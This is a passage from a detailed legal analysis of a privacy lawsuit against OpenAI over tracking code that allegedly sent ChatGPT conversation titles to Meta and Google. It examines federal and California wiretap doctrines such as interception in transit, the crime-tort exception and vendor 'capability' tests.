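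Chhabria's decision does not bind Judge Huff, and it came at a later stage than Couture's case has reached. When Eating Recovery Center had earlier moved to dismiss, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Doe's claim proceed because she alleged that Meta's code redirected communications "simultaneously" and instantaneously. That order relied on a 2023 decision from the Southern District, *Cousin v. Sharp Healthcare*. Chhabria later listed another Southern District decision, *Esparza v. UAG Escondido*, among those that seem to accept near-simultaneous capture. Couture similarly alleges that the code sends topics "in real time" and that Meta and Google "immediately" view the data they receive. The second allegation could satisfy the looser approach, but it describes reading after receipt, which would be too late under Chhabria's approach.

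Since his ruling, other judges in his district have let tracking claims continue. National Law Review's *CROSS SITE TRACKING SURVIVES* (2026) reported that Judge Susan Illston allowed section 631 and ECPA claims against the advertising company OpenX in January 2026. In June, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against the online pharmacy Express Scripts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026), the plaintiff alleged that Meta learned the contents of his communications before Express Scripts did. Couture cannot allege this about a title, because OpenAI wrote it.

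### A title written after the question arrives

The original complaint doesn't discuss how the law applies to a machine-written title, and MLex and MediaPost don't mention the issue in their reports on OpenAI's August motion. The arguments described here are therefore analysis of what each side could argue about the title, and neither side is known to have made them.

OpenAI's server sends the finished title to the user's browser, where the tracking code copies it. The code may have intercepted the user's question, OpenAI's reply, or neither, depending on whether a judge focuses on the question that led to the title or on the title's delivery.

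Couture could argue that Meta intercepted her question because it learned what she was asking almost as soon as she asked. The law protects information about a message's meaning, so paraphrasing the message should not remove that protection. Otherwise a website could summarize everything its users typed, send the summaries to advertisers and avoid the wiretap laws. Thomas's concern about letting common methods of intrusion escape the law would support her.

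OpenAI could answer that the question had already arrived. Suppose Ana writes to Ben about her biopsy, and Ben reads the letter and files it in a folder labeled "Ana's biopsy" where a colleague can see it. The colleague learns what the letter was about, and Ben may have betrayed a confidence, but nobody intercepted the letter. ChatGPT's title similarly comes from the copy of the question that OpenAI received. Under *Konop* and Chhabria's definition of transit, that seems to defeat the claim that Meta intercepted the question.

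Recent suits over AI tools that summarize conversations support treating a summary as contents, but they do not show that anyone captured a ChatGPT user's question in transit. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that many but not all recent rulings on tools that transcribe and summarize customer calls have favored the plaintiffs. In August, a federal judge in California let claims of real-time interception proceed against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes virtual meetings, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). In those cases an outside company's tool allegedly listened to the conversation itself, whereas Meta and Google received only a title that OpenAI, the intended recipient of the question, had already produced.

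Couture's better argument is that the code intercepted OpenAI's reply. The wiretap laws protect messages a person receives as well as those she sends, and Bursor & Fisher allege interception of communications both "to" and "from" users. OpenAI's server sends the title to the user over the internet, and the tracker copies it exactly. On this view, the title is the message, so Couture does not need to connect a paraphrase to her question.

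OpenAI could make a good argument that the title was no longer in transit. Tests on other chatbot sites showed that the tracking code reads the title from the page, so the title must already have reached the browser. A judge who follows Chhabria could agree, even if the code copied the title a fraction of a second after it arrived. Couture could reply that reaching the browser is only part of the delivery, and that the Seventh Circuit found interception where copies were made at the same time as the originals.

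The other response comes from a less noticed part of *Internet Tracking*, where the plaintiffs also claimed that Facebook had accessed a stored communication by copying the page address shown in the browser's toolbar. Thomas rejected this claim, finding that the toolbar text was only "a visual indication" of where the browser was and separate from the request it had sent. OpenAI could describe a tab title the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the browser already has the address when it requests a page, while OpenAI's server has to send it the title.

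OpenAI could also argue that the trackers intercepted neither message, because they sent a new report about a page that the browser had already loaded. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Internet Tracking*, but there the second request duplicated the first. Doe's browser requested addresses on Eating Recovery Center's website that contained the revealing words, whereas a ChatGPT user's browser requests an address made of random characters and receives the revealing words from OpenAI. A duplicate of that request would therefore not include the contents of a message under *Zynga*. This is a weakness in the complaint's technical account, which describes code duplicating a browser's request for a page.

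The question theory is even weaker for reopened conversations. If ChatGPT sent titles when users returned to old conversations, as the chatbot sites in the Stony Brook timing tests did, a title might reach Meta days after the user asked her question, when it was already in storage. The reply theory would still hold, because reopening a conversation makes OpenAI's server send the page again, possibly with the title.

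At this stage, Huff could accept the allegation of "real time" transmission and leave the details for later, as judges did in the similar cases. She does not have to accept an allegation that the complaint's own exhibits contradict, and the exhibits show a title that differs from the question. But they do not show when OpenAI sent that title to the browser. OpenAI's server logs could show when it did, and comparing them with the times of the trackers' requests would show how long after the title arrived the code copied it.

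## The federal claim: one-party consent and its exception

Couture's federal claim depends on an exception to one-party consent, because OpenAI was a party to every conversation in the case. The exception applies to interceptions made in order to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as an invasion of privacy. Trial judges disagree about whether the exception covers tracking for advertising.

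### What Count I alleges

The main prohibition, 18 U.S.C. 2511(1)(a), applies to anyone who intentionally intercepts an electronic communication, tries to intercept one, or "procures any other person" to do so. Couture accuses OpenAI of all three. She must show that someone intentionally used a device to acquire the contents of a message in transit, and that OpenAI is legally responsible for it.

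Bursor & Fisher list the tracking code, users' browsers and phones, and the companies' servers as devices. They also list "the plan" that OpenAI, Meta and Google carried out, although a plan is not ordinarily a device. Listing it probably doesn't hurt the claim, because judges have often accepted software as a device.

Count I also relies on section 2511(1)(c), which forbids intentionally disclosing the contents of a communication, and section 2511(1)(d), which forbids intentionally using them. Both apply only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the information came from an unlawful interception, so these claims also fail if the interception was lawful. The disclosure claim has another problem, because the complaint treats the same transfer to Meta and Google as both the interception and the disclosure of something OpenAI had already intercepted.

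Under section 2520(a), anyone whose communication is "intercepted, disclosed, or intentionally used" in violation of the law can sue to recover from the person or entity "which engaged in that violation". The section does not mention procuring an interception, which matters if OpenAI only arranged for others to intercept.

### OpenAI as a party to the conversation

Under section 2511(2)(d), a private person may intercept a communication if that person is a party to it or if one of the parties has consented beforehand. This protects OpenAI if it did the intercepting, because it was a party, and also if Meta and Google did it, because OpenAI had consented by installing their code.

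The Ninth Circuit applied the party rule in October 2025 in *Karwowski v. Gen Digital*. The plaintiffs had installed an anti-tracking browser extension and alleged that its maker, Gen Digital, intercepted their communications with search engines. They argued that the extension was a known party to their browsing but that the company was not. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025), the court affirmed the dismissal of their ECPA and CIPA claims because they had failed to allege that Gen Digital was not a party. The decision is an unpublished memorandum, so it does not bind Judge Huff. But Couture has a weaker argument than the Karwowski plaintiffs that the defendant was not a party, because she knew she was writing to OpenAI.

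Couture could instead dispute what OpenAI consented to. In *Pharmatrak*, the First Circuit held that drug companies had not consented to the collection of visitors' personal details, because they had hired Pharmatrak on the understanding that it would not collect any. If nobody at OpenAI realized that the trackers were sending conversation titles, she could say that OpenAI never agreed to that. But this argument would undermine her case, because section 2511(1)(a) covers only intentional conduct, and a company that did not know about an interception could hardly have intended it. Pharmatrak later won because the evidence did not show that it had meant to collect the details.

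### The exception for crimes and torts

One-party consent does not protect someone who listens in "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" that violates federal or state law. The bill that became the 1968 wiretap statute had no such limit at first. Senator Philip Hart objected that people could secretly record their own conversations for blackmail or to steal business secrets, and he proposed the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, recounts this history in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) to argue that Congress was concerned with people who intend harm. The brief supports a hospital system that patients had sued over tracking code.

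Blackmail is the simplest example. If Ben secretly records a call with Ana to blackmail her, the recording is the interception and the blackmail is a separate crime. Courts generally agree that the interception cannot also count as the separate crime. Otherwise, anyone who broke a stricter state wiretap law would automatically lose the federal protection, and one-party consent would mean little in California.

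The Ninth Circuit adopted this rule in *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about a television reporter's hidden camera. The plaintiffs argued that the taping itself was a tort, but they lost because they had not alleged that ABC taped them in order to commit a further crime or tort. In *Planned Parenthood v. Newman* (2022), the court applied the same rule to anti-abortion activists who had secretly recorded Planned Parenthood's staff, and overturned a jury verdict on the federal wiretap claim. Huff has to follow both decisions. The Third Circuit reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 case about Google's cookies, writing that the wrongful acts must be "secondary to the acquisition of the communication".

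### The argument about advertising profiles

Couture's lawyers argue that the separate wrong is what Meta and Google do with the data after receiving it. They rely on *Brown v. Google*, a 2021 decision about Google's collection of data from people who used private browsing. Judge Lucy Koh of the Northern District of California found that associating the data with "preexisting user profiles" was a further use that satisfied the exception. Couture alleges that Meta and Google similarly match ChatGPT topics to people's accounts and use the results to target advertising.

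The matching comes after the copying, so it is at least a separate act. But the defendant in *Brown*, Google, both collected the data and added it to profiles. Couture is suing OpenAI, and she alleges that Meta and Google build the profiles.

This raises the problem of whose purpose counts. If Meta intercepted the topics, its purpose may well have been to build profiles, and OpenAI's consent would no longer make the interception lawful. But OpenAI would then be liable only for arranging what Meta did. If OpenAI intercepted the topics, Couture can sue it directly, but she has to show that it collected them to commit a crime or tort. The complaint's best support for this is the allegation that Meta's code helped OpenAI advertise to its own users on other sites.

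The complaint also cites two 2024 cases, *Marden v. LMND Medical Group* and *R.C. v. Walgreen*. They are closer on this point because the defendants owned the websites, but LMND provided medical care online and Walgreens runs pharmacies. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what health care providers, insurers and their contractors can do with patients' information, and it makes some knowing disclosures a crime. When a hospital sends patient data to an advertising company, plaintiffs can point to HIPAA as a separate law the disclosure may have broken.

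Count I does not invoke HIPAA, which generally doesn't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot. If someone typed the same symptoms into ChatGPT and into a hospital's website, only the hospital would normally have duties under that law.

Other plaintiffs have relied on different laws. In June 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let the plaintiffs in *Baker v. Index Exchange* rely on alleged violations of Justice Department rules on bulk transfers of sensitive data. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of the DOJ Bulk Sensitive Data Regulations* called the ruling the first of its kind. Another Illinois judge accepted a federal student privacy law as the basis for the separate wrong in a case against an online college. Couture names only CIPA and "invasion of privacy, among others".

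### Whether a profit motive defeats the claim

Companies that use tracking code argue that they wanted to sell or advertise something, not to commit a tort. That argument succeeded in June 2025 in *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare*. Two patients had used the health care provider's website, and one checked test results for a heart condition there, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025). They objected to the provider sharing their information with Facebook and Google. The judge held that collecting browsing data for "commercial purposes or advantages" does not trigger the exception, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Clarifies Federal Wiretap Act's Crime Tort Exception* (2025). In *Progin v. UMass Memorial Health Care*, decided in March 2026, the same court endorsed what Inside Class Actions called a "heightened intent requirement"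 in *Another Federal Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Premised on Crime Tort Exception* (2026).

Judge Seeger (2026) took the opposite view in *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health*, three days before *Progin*. Patients in Illinois alleged that a health system's MyChart portal sent their personal information to Facebook in violation of HIPAA. The health system replied that it had shared the information for marketing. Seeger found that purpose irrelevant because he read "criminal or tortious" in the statute as describing the act, not the purpose. In his view, it was enough that the health system intended an act that was unlawful, even if it did not intend to break the law.

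Seeger compared this to speeding, since a driver can get a ticket without setting out to break the speed limit. The analogy is imperfect because ordinary speeding laws do not mention purpose, while this exception applies only when someone intercepts a message in order to do something else. But his reading fits how people usually commit wrongs for money. If Ben records Ana to sell the recording to a tabloid, he wants the money, but he also intends the sale.

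OpenAI could respond that the Ninth Circuit, in *Newman*, described the exception as covering a recording made with "a criminal or tortious purpose", the reading Seeger rejected. But *Newman* was not about whether seeking profit makes a purpose lawful, so the phrase does not settle the question.

Fisher Phillips' *Multi-Court Split on Website Tracking Federal Wiretapping Claims Creates Compliance Confusion*, written by a law firm that advises businesses, describes several decisions from courts within the Ninth Circuit:

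| Decision | Defendant | Did the judge accept the exception? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lakes v. Ubisoft* (N.D. Cal., April 2025) | Video game company | No | Seeking advertising revenue was not enough |
| *Semien v. PubMatic* and *Krzyzek v. OpenX* (N.D. Cal., January 2026) | Data brokers | Yes | Profiling people could invade their privacy, even if done for profit |
| *Zocco v. Nelnet* (N.D. Cal., January 2026) | Student loan company | No | A crime or tort had to be a primary or determining purpose |
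| *Nichols v. PeaceHealth* (W.D. Wash., March 2026) | Health care provider | No | The plaintiff gave no facts showing an unlawful purpose |
| *Garcia v. Truist* (C.D. Cal., March 2026) | Bank | Yes | Collecting and disclosing sensitive information could invade privacy |

The judges who accepted the exception were ruling on motions to dismiss, so they decided only that the allegations were plausible. Judges disagree even within the Northern District of California, which issued *Semien* and *Krzyzek* on January 27, 2026, and *Zocco* two days later.

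A monthly survey on LexBlog (2026) counted seven decisions on the exception in January, and five favored plaintiffs. One was from the Southern District of California, where Couture's case is pending. The plaintiff in that decision had booked medical appointments on a website with Facebook's tracking code, and the judge rejected the argument that a commercial purpose cannot be tortious. The ruling helps Couture, though she lacks the medical relationship. In another, a shoe retailer made the same argument and lost, so the exception is no longer limited to health care.

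Three of the five rulings for plaintiffs involved data brokers, whose business is collecting and selling information about people, so their purpose in building profiles is easier to infer than OpenAI's. *Garcia* is a better comparison because Truist, like OpenAI, allegedly put another company's tracking code on its own website. The judge required the wrongful purpose to be independent of the interception and to exist at the time of the interception, but still let the claim proceed.

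Plaintiffs have also kept losing federal wiretap claims. In September 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed one against the investment company Vanguard but let the plaintiffs try again, according to Law360's *Vanguard Trims But Can't Shake Users' Data Tracking Suit*. After Blue Shield of California won dismissal of a similar claim, the consultant Phil Richards argued in *Calif. Wiretap Ruling May Reshape Pixel Tracking Litigation* that complaints about tracking code tend to oversimplify or misdescribe how browsers work. Couture's account of the code duplicating page requests is open to the same criticism.

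Appeals in *Goulart* and *Stein* could narrow the disagreement. The First Circuit heard argument in *Goulart* on April 6, 2026, and judges skeptically questioned the health care provider's lawyer, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Purpose’ Targeted by First Circuit in Wiretapping Oral Argument* (2026). Seeger thought his reading was clearly right, but he asked the Seventh Circuit to review it because other judges had disagreed.

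The Chamber of Commerce urged the Seventh Circuit to reverse him, partly under the rule of lenity. On August 12, the privacy group EPIC (2026) announced a brief supporting the patients. As of early December 2026, no decision in either appeal appears to have been reported. Neither decision would bind Huff, and both appeals concern patients' medical information. Even if the patients win and the profit motive is no longer a defense, Couture will still have to identify a separate unlawful act.

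### CIPA and invasion of privacy as the separate wrong

Most of CIPA does not give Couture the separate crime or tort that *Sussman* requires. Reading a message in transit under section 631, or recording a confidential communication under section 632, would be the same act as the federal interception.

Section 631 also forbids using information obtained by violating the section, which gives Couture a more promising argument. Adding an intercepted topic to an advertising profile would be such a use, and it happens after the interception. However, she would first have to show that Meta or Google read the topic in transit, which is one of the weaker parts of her case. OpenAI could also argue that this theory would largely undo *Sussman*. People who intercept messages nearly always plan to use them, so a CIPA violation would again remove the protection of one-party consent in almost every case.

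The other wrong she pleads is invasion of privacy, which includes intrusion upon seclusion. Under California law, intrusion has two elements:

- The defendant intentionally intruded into a place, conversation or matter in which the plaintiff reasonably expected privacy.
- The intrusion was highly offensive to a reasonable person.

A claim under California's Constitution requires a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and an invasion serious enough to be an egregious breach of social norms. The tests overlap, and in *Internet Tracking* the Ninth Circuit considered them together. It let both claims against Facebook proceed and held that it could not decide at the pleading stage whether the tracking was highly offensive.

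OpenAI would probably cite *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), in which a California appeals court called obtaining customers' addresses for marketing "routine commercial behavior". Sending Meta the topic "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" might seem similarly routine, but sending the topic of someone's medical question would be harder to describe that way. The original complaint includes none of Couture's own questions or titles, so Huff has little to go on in judging how offensive the disclosure was.

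An intrusion claim is circular in the same way as a CIPA claim. The tort concerns gaining access to something private, so it is complete once Meta obtains the topic, which is also when the alleged interception occurs. Meta's later use of the topic may be harmful, but it isn't clearly another intrusion.

The constitutional claim fits better because California's right to privacy also covers the spread and misuse of sensitive information. Count IV uses similar language. Couture could argue that adding a medical topic to an advertising profile misuses the information, even if Meta obtained it lawfully. One of the January rulings against data brokers supports this argument. The judge found that disclosing and using people's information for advertising could plausibly be "an independent invasion of privacy beyond the act of intercepting the information alone".

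Count I may therefore depend on Count IV. National Law Review reported that Judge Susan Illston let the intrusion claim in *Krzyzek* proceed along with the wiretap claims. According to LexBlog's survey, the plaintiffs satisfied the federal exception by successfully pleading invasion of privacy. If Huff dismisses Count IV because the tracking was not offensive enough, Couture will lose her best candidate for the separate wrong.

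### Liability for procuring an interception

Even if the exception applies, Couture has to show that section 2520 lets her recover from OpenAI. In *Kirch v. Embarq Management Co.* (2012), customers sued their internet provider, Embarq, which had let an advertising company, NebuAd, install equipment on its network to track their browsing. The Tenth Circuit ruled for Embarq. It held that Embarq was not civilly liable for NebuAd's conduct, and that Embarq had not intercepted anything itself because it had no more access to customers' data than it normally did as their provider.

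OpenAI could make the same argument. The trackers gave conversation titles to Meta and Google, but they did not give OpenAI access to any conversation it could not already read.

The history of section 2520 also favors OpenAI. The 1968 version expressly allowed suits against someone who procured an interception. Congress removed that language in 1986 but left "procures" in the criminal prohibition, which suggests that it wanted prosecutors, not private plaintiffs, to pursue people who arrange interceptions.

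Plaintiffs answer that procuring an interception is itself a violation of section 2511(1)(a), so a company that does it has "engaged in that violation". But "that violation" seems to refer to the interception, disclosure or use of a communication. Section 2520 lists those three acts and doesn't mention procuring. *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime Tort Exception* (Cahoy, 2026) describes a passage in *Nichols* in which the Washington judge said that most courts reject procurement liability. The judge dismissed the claim but allowed the plaintiff to amend it. In January, however, the Illinois judge in the online college case held that the plaintiff had adequately alleged that the college procured others to intercept students' data.

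In *Freeman v. DirecTV* (2006), the Ninth Circuit refused to allow civil claims for aiding or conspiring in violations of the companion statute on stored communications. That statute's civil provision, like the wiretap statute's, refers to the person or entity that "engaged in that violation". Couture could distinguish *Freeman* because the wiretap statute expressly prohibits procuring, but she would still have to explain why Congress removed the reference to procuring from the section that lets her sue.

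She could avoid the problem by arguing that OpenAI intercepted its own conversations. In *Stein*, Seeger accepted a broad definition of interception under which even a party can intercept, because someone who listens to a caller acquires what the caller says. On this theory, OpenAI intercepted users' questions by receiving them, and the exception would remove its protection if it received them in order to disclose them unlawfully.

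This theory is difficult because OpenAI receives questions mainly so that ChatGPT can answer them. The same could be said of a hospital that receives messages through its portal, and Seeger let that claim proceed. But a judge who requires the wrong to be the primary or determining purpose would probably reject the theory. Couture could respond by focusing only on what the tracking code collected, since the code's purpose was more plausibly advertising. Her claim would then again treat Meta and Google as the companies doing the intercepting.

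### Whether *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* helps OpenAI

A different federal defense succeeded in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. The plaintiff alleged that RingCentral, which supplied telephone service for dental clinics supported by Heartland, used AI to transcribe, summarize and analyze callers' conversations without their knowledge. She brought only a federal wiretap claim. On January 13, 2026, a judge in the Northern District of Illinois dismissed it without prejudice.

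Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, explain that the judge found the plaintiff's injury sufficient for standing, then dismissed the claim on its merits. LexBlog's survey reports that apparently the same case was dismissed for lack of standing. Farley and Saladrigas's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and cites the opinion.

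The judge relied on 18 U.S.C. 2510(5)(a)(ii), which excludes equipment from the definition of an intercepting device if a communications provider uses it in the ordinary course of its business. Some judges require a connection between the interception and the service the provider offers, while others accept any legitimate business purpose. The *Lisota* judge found that RingCentral met both standards because it was selling an AI-powered communications service, and listening to calls was essential to that service.

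OpenAI would first have to show that it provides an electronic communication service, which the statute defines as one that gives users the ability to send or receive communications. RingCentral carries calls between other people, whereas ChatGPT users exchange messages with OpenAI's own system. A judge could decide that a company does not become a provider just by communicating with people through its website. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a judge in the Northern District of California rejected the argument that Amazon was such a provider.

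If OpenAI does qualify, *Lisota* could protect its use of AI to summarize a question as a conversation title, since that resembles RingCentral's call summaries and helps users find old chats. Sending the title to Meta or Google is different. The *Lisota* judge distinguished cases in which companies used intercepted messages for targeted advertising, because those interceptions served a separate business goal. ChatGPT does not need advertising trackers to answer questions, and it kept working after OpenAI removed them.

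## California section 631: liability for helping others listen

Being a party to the conversation protects OpenAI less under California law than under federal law. California courts agree that people cannot eavesdrop on their own conversations, so Couture cannot easily accuse OpenAI of listening in on ChatGPT. But section 631 also covers anyone who helps an outsider listen, and Couture accuses OpenAI of this in Count II. She has to prove that Meta or Google broke the law and that OpenAI helped, though she has not sued Meta or Google.

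### The four clauses

The prohibitions in subdivision (a) of California's *Penal Code section 631* form one very long sentence, which judges divide into four clauses.

| Clause | What it forbids | How it fits Couture's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping | Intentionally tapping, or making an unauthorized connection with, a telegraph or telephone "wire, line, cable, or instrument" | Poorly, because most judges limit it to telephones |
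| Reading | Willfully reading, or trying to read or learn, the contents of a message in transit without everyone's consent | It could cover Meta and Google, but not OpenAI, which was a party |
| Use | Using or passing on information obtained by tapping or reading | Only if someone has already violated one of the clauses above |
| Aiding | Aiding, agreeing with, employing or conspiring with someone to do any of these things | It could cover OpenAI, if Meta or Google committed a violation |

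Couture's claim combines the reading and aiding clauses. She alleges that Meta and Google read the communications and that OpenAI aided them by installing their code.

Bursor & Fisher do not plead the section 631 claim very carefully. In Count II they quote all four clauses and list "machines, instruments, or contrivances" such as browsers, servers and a "plan". That phrase comes from the tapping clause. The reading clause covers reading "in any unauthorized manner" and does not require a device, so the list is mostly unnecessary. They also accuse OpenAI of "permitting" Meta and Google to receive users' messages. The statute requires the defendant to aid, agree with, employ or conspire with someone "to unlawfully do, or permit, or cause to be done" a forbidden act. Just allowing the act may not be enough, though a company that adds tracking code to its own website has done more than that.

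### Why a party can be liable for helping

California's party exception comes from a dispute over a secretly recorded phone call. In 1973, Harold Rogers, a candidate for the San Jose city council, asked to use the council chambers for free for a meeting of his group, Taxpayers Unanimous. Robert Ulrich, the city's public information officer, called to tell him that the group apparently did not qualify. Rogers became angry and threatened to have Ulrich fired. Ulrich secretly recorded the rest of the call through a tape recorder jack on his phone, and later played part of the tape for the vice mayor.

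In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the California Court of Appeal held that Ulrich had not violated section 631 because a caller always knows the person on the other end is listening, so "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". In *Warden v. Kahn* (1979), another panel of the same court called section 631 "quite ambiguous" but followed *Rogers*. Under this rule, OpenAI did not eavesdrop by receiving or storing what users typed.

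The California Supreme Court dealt with an outside listener in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985). After Richard Ribas and his wife divorced, she went to Joan Clark's place of business to telephone him and asked Clark to listen on an extension. Clark later testified about the call, and Ribas sued her. Justice Stanley Mosk wrote that the legislature had meant to protect callers when the person on the other end "permits an outsider to tap his telephone or listen in on the call". He also agreed with the result in *Rogers*. Clark could not secretly listen to the call, although the former wife could take part in it.

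Ribas sued the listener, not his former wife, who had invited her to listen. Couture has sued OpenAI, which is in the former wife's position, rather than the listener. The aiding clause could make someone who invites a listener liable.

Mosk's opinion also gives Couture some support for arguing that section 631 covers a title copied as it arrives, since federal judges have to follow the California Supreme Court on the meaning of California law. Clark argued that a telephone message is no longer in transit once it reaches its destination. Mosk replied that the section also covers messages "being sent from, or received at" a place in California, and he italicized those words. But Clark heard the conversation live, so Mosk did not have to decide how long a message is still "being received".

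Another part of the opinion favors OpenAI. Mosk distinguished repeating a conversation secondhand from letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it as it happens. Section 631 does not remove the risk that someone will repeat what they were told in confidence. OpenAI could argue that a conversation title is a secondhand account, since its system writes the title after reading the question. Couture could reply that the title is itself a message from OpenAI, and that Meta and Google received it at almost the same moment as the user. Mosk said the second auditor could be a "mechanical device", so it should not matter that software did the copying.

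### *Gutierrez v. Converse* and the tapping clause

Nora Gutierrez used her iPhone to send messages through a chat feature on the website of the shoe company Converse. Salesforce, a business software company, helped operate the feature. Gutierrez claimed that Salesforce had violated the tapping and reading clauses and that Converse had aided it. Like Couture, she sued the website's owner and not the supplier.

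In July 2024, Judge Kenly Kiya Kato of the Central District of California granted Converse summary judgment. She held that the tapping clause applies only to telephone communications, according to National Law Review, and that Salesforce had not unlawfully intercepted the chats, which it encrypted in transit and kept on password-protected servers. Converse had also argued that Salesforce merely provided a tool for Converse to use, Kato wrote in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc.*

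The Ninth Circuit affirmed her decision a year later in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc.* (2025), without deciding whether the tapping clause covers the internet. The panel found no evidence that Salesforce had made an unauthorized connection through a telephone line or instrument. On the reading clause, Gutierrez relied on the encryption that Salesforce added to each message and on a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. The panel wrote that this evidence showed, at best, that Salesforce "could read" the messages, not that it had read them or tried to. Because Gutierrez had not established a violation by Salesforce, her aiding claim against Converse also failed.

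Judge Jay Bybee agreed with the result but would have held that the tapping clause does not apply to the internet at all. He argued that in 1967 telephones were connected by wires and had one use, whereas a smartphone is a small computer. California had added provisions for cellular and cordless phones in 1985, 1990 and 1992, and one that mentions websites and social media in 2017. It had never updated the tapping clause, and Bybee wrote that doing so was not the court's job.

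Bybee thought people like Gutierrez could turn to the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 law on how businesses handle personal information. The act is a doubtful substitute here because the provision he cited lets consumers sue when poor security leads to the theft or disclosure of their data, whereas Couture alleges that OpenAI chose to put the tracking code on its site.

The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind Judge Huff, and Bybee wrote only for himself. But other judges had read the tapping clause the same way. Bybee cited *Rodriguez v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 2024 decision from Huff's district, which cited five more cases. Some plaintiffs argue that a smartphone is still a telephone "instrument". Couture could not easily make that argument, because the original complaint describes her using Facebook on a computer, in the same browser she used for ChatGPT.

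Losing the tapping clause therefore does little harm to Couture's case, but Bybee's historical argument could do more. He wrote that the legislative history suggests all of section 631(a) concerns telephone conversations, which would also exclude her reading claim. He did not apply the argument to the reading clause, and doing so would be difficult because that clause is worded more broadly and does not mention telephones.

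### Tape recorder or outside listener

If Ben can record his own call with Ana, he can presumably buy a tape recorder to do it. The case is harder if the recorder sends a copy of every tape to its manufacturer. Judges have to decide whether a company that supplies software to a website is more like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the woman who listened on the extension in *Ribas*.

The Northern District of California's *Graham v. Noom, Inc* (2021) is the leading decision for treating the supplier as a tape recorder. Noom, a weight-loss app, used FullStory's software to record what people did on its website, including their keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling. Noom could replay the recordings and said it used them to improve the site. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claims. She compared the software to Ulrich's tape recorder because FullStory captured the data only for Noom's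 use. According to Bloomberg Law's *Noom and Its Vendor Dodge ‘Eavesdropping’ Claim From Consumers* (2021), she distinguished FullStory from companies such as Facebook that had tracked people for marketing. Some lawyers call this the "extension" approach because it treats the supplier as an extension of the website's owner.

Judge Charles Breyer took the other side in January 2023. Florentino Javier had visited Assurance IQ's website in 2019 to get a life insurance quote. According to the Northern District of California's *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023), he alleged that software from a company called ActiveProspect recorded his keystrokes and clicks from the moment he opened the page and stored them on ActiveProspect's servers. He learned of the recording more than a year later, after his lawyer wrote to the company about a different dispute. The Ninth Circuit had revived his case in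 2022 on a question of consent but left open whether ActiveProspect was a third party.

Breyer dismissed Javier's complaint because Javier had sued too late. But TCPAWorld's *CIPA Sunday Active Prospect Scores Another Win but the Battle Isn't Over* (2023) reported that he rejected two of the defense's main arguments, including the one that ActiveProspect was an extension of Assurance. He thought the *Graham* approach added a requirement that the reading clause does not contain. Section 631 deals with the use of information in a separate clause, so a listener can violate the reading clause without using what it hears. Breyer asked whether ActiveProspect was able to use the recordings for its own purposes, which became known as the capability test.

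The capability test fits *Ribas* well, because Clark would still have been an unannounced listener if she had promised to forget the call. But the test can also make almost any supplier an eavesdropper, since a company that stores readable data on its servers can usually read it. Much depends on whether "capability" means that the supplier could technically use the data or that its contract allows it to. Under the technical reading, *Graham* would protect very few suppliers, at least when their software runs on their own computers.

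Other judges found the choice difficult. In a ruling quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, one called it "a close question" whether recording software from a company called Jornaya was more like "a tape recorder or a secret listener".

### The capability test since 2025

In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin applied the test to Google in *Ambriz v. Google*. Callers to the customer service lines of companies including Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's AI software listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the agents. Google responded that its terms barred it from training its models on the calls without its business customers' permission. Lin let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the calls for training. Her reasoning is close to the technical version of the test.

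Six months later, Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. ConverseNow supplies restaurants with an AI assistant that handles telephone calls, drive-through orders and text messages, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Eliza Taylor called Domino's to order a pizza and thought she was dealing only with the restaurant. She alleged that the call went through ConverseNow's servers, which recorded her name, address and credit card details. Illston found it plausible that ConverseNow was a third party because it allegedly used callers' data to improve its own products, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Beeler might have reached the same result, since ConverseNow allegedly did more than record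 calls for Domino's.

The same is true of *Valencia v. Invoca*, decided in November 2025 in the Southern District, where Couture's case is pending. Invoca's software records calls to businesses and analyzes them with AI. Farley and Saladrigas report that the judge adopted the "mere capability" approach but also found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged actual use. They count two other decisions that took the capability approach, one each from the Northern and Eastern districts.

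Earlier rulings in the Southern District were less definite. In a 2024 case about the chat feature on the website of Kohl's, a department store chain, the judge described the disagreement but put off resolving it until after the pleading stage. Baker McKenzie's *United States California Court Decision a Reminder to Review Website Privacy Practices* (2024) reports that some courts compare a software supplier to someone pressing an ear against a door, while others compare it to a tape recorder. In *Jones v. Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2024), Judge James Lorenz of the same district refused in July 2024 to dismiss California privacy claims against the exercise company Peloton. None of these rulings binds Huff, who does not seem to have taken a widely reported position.

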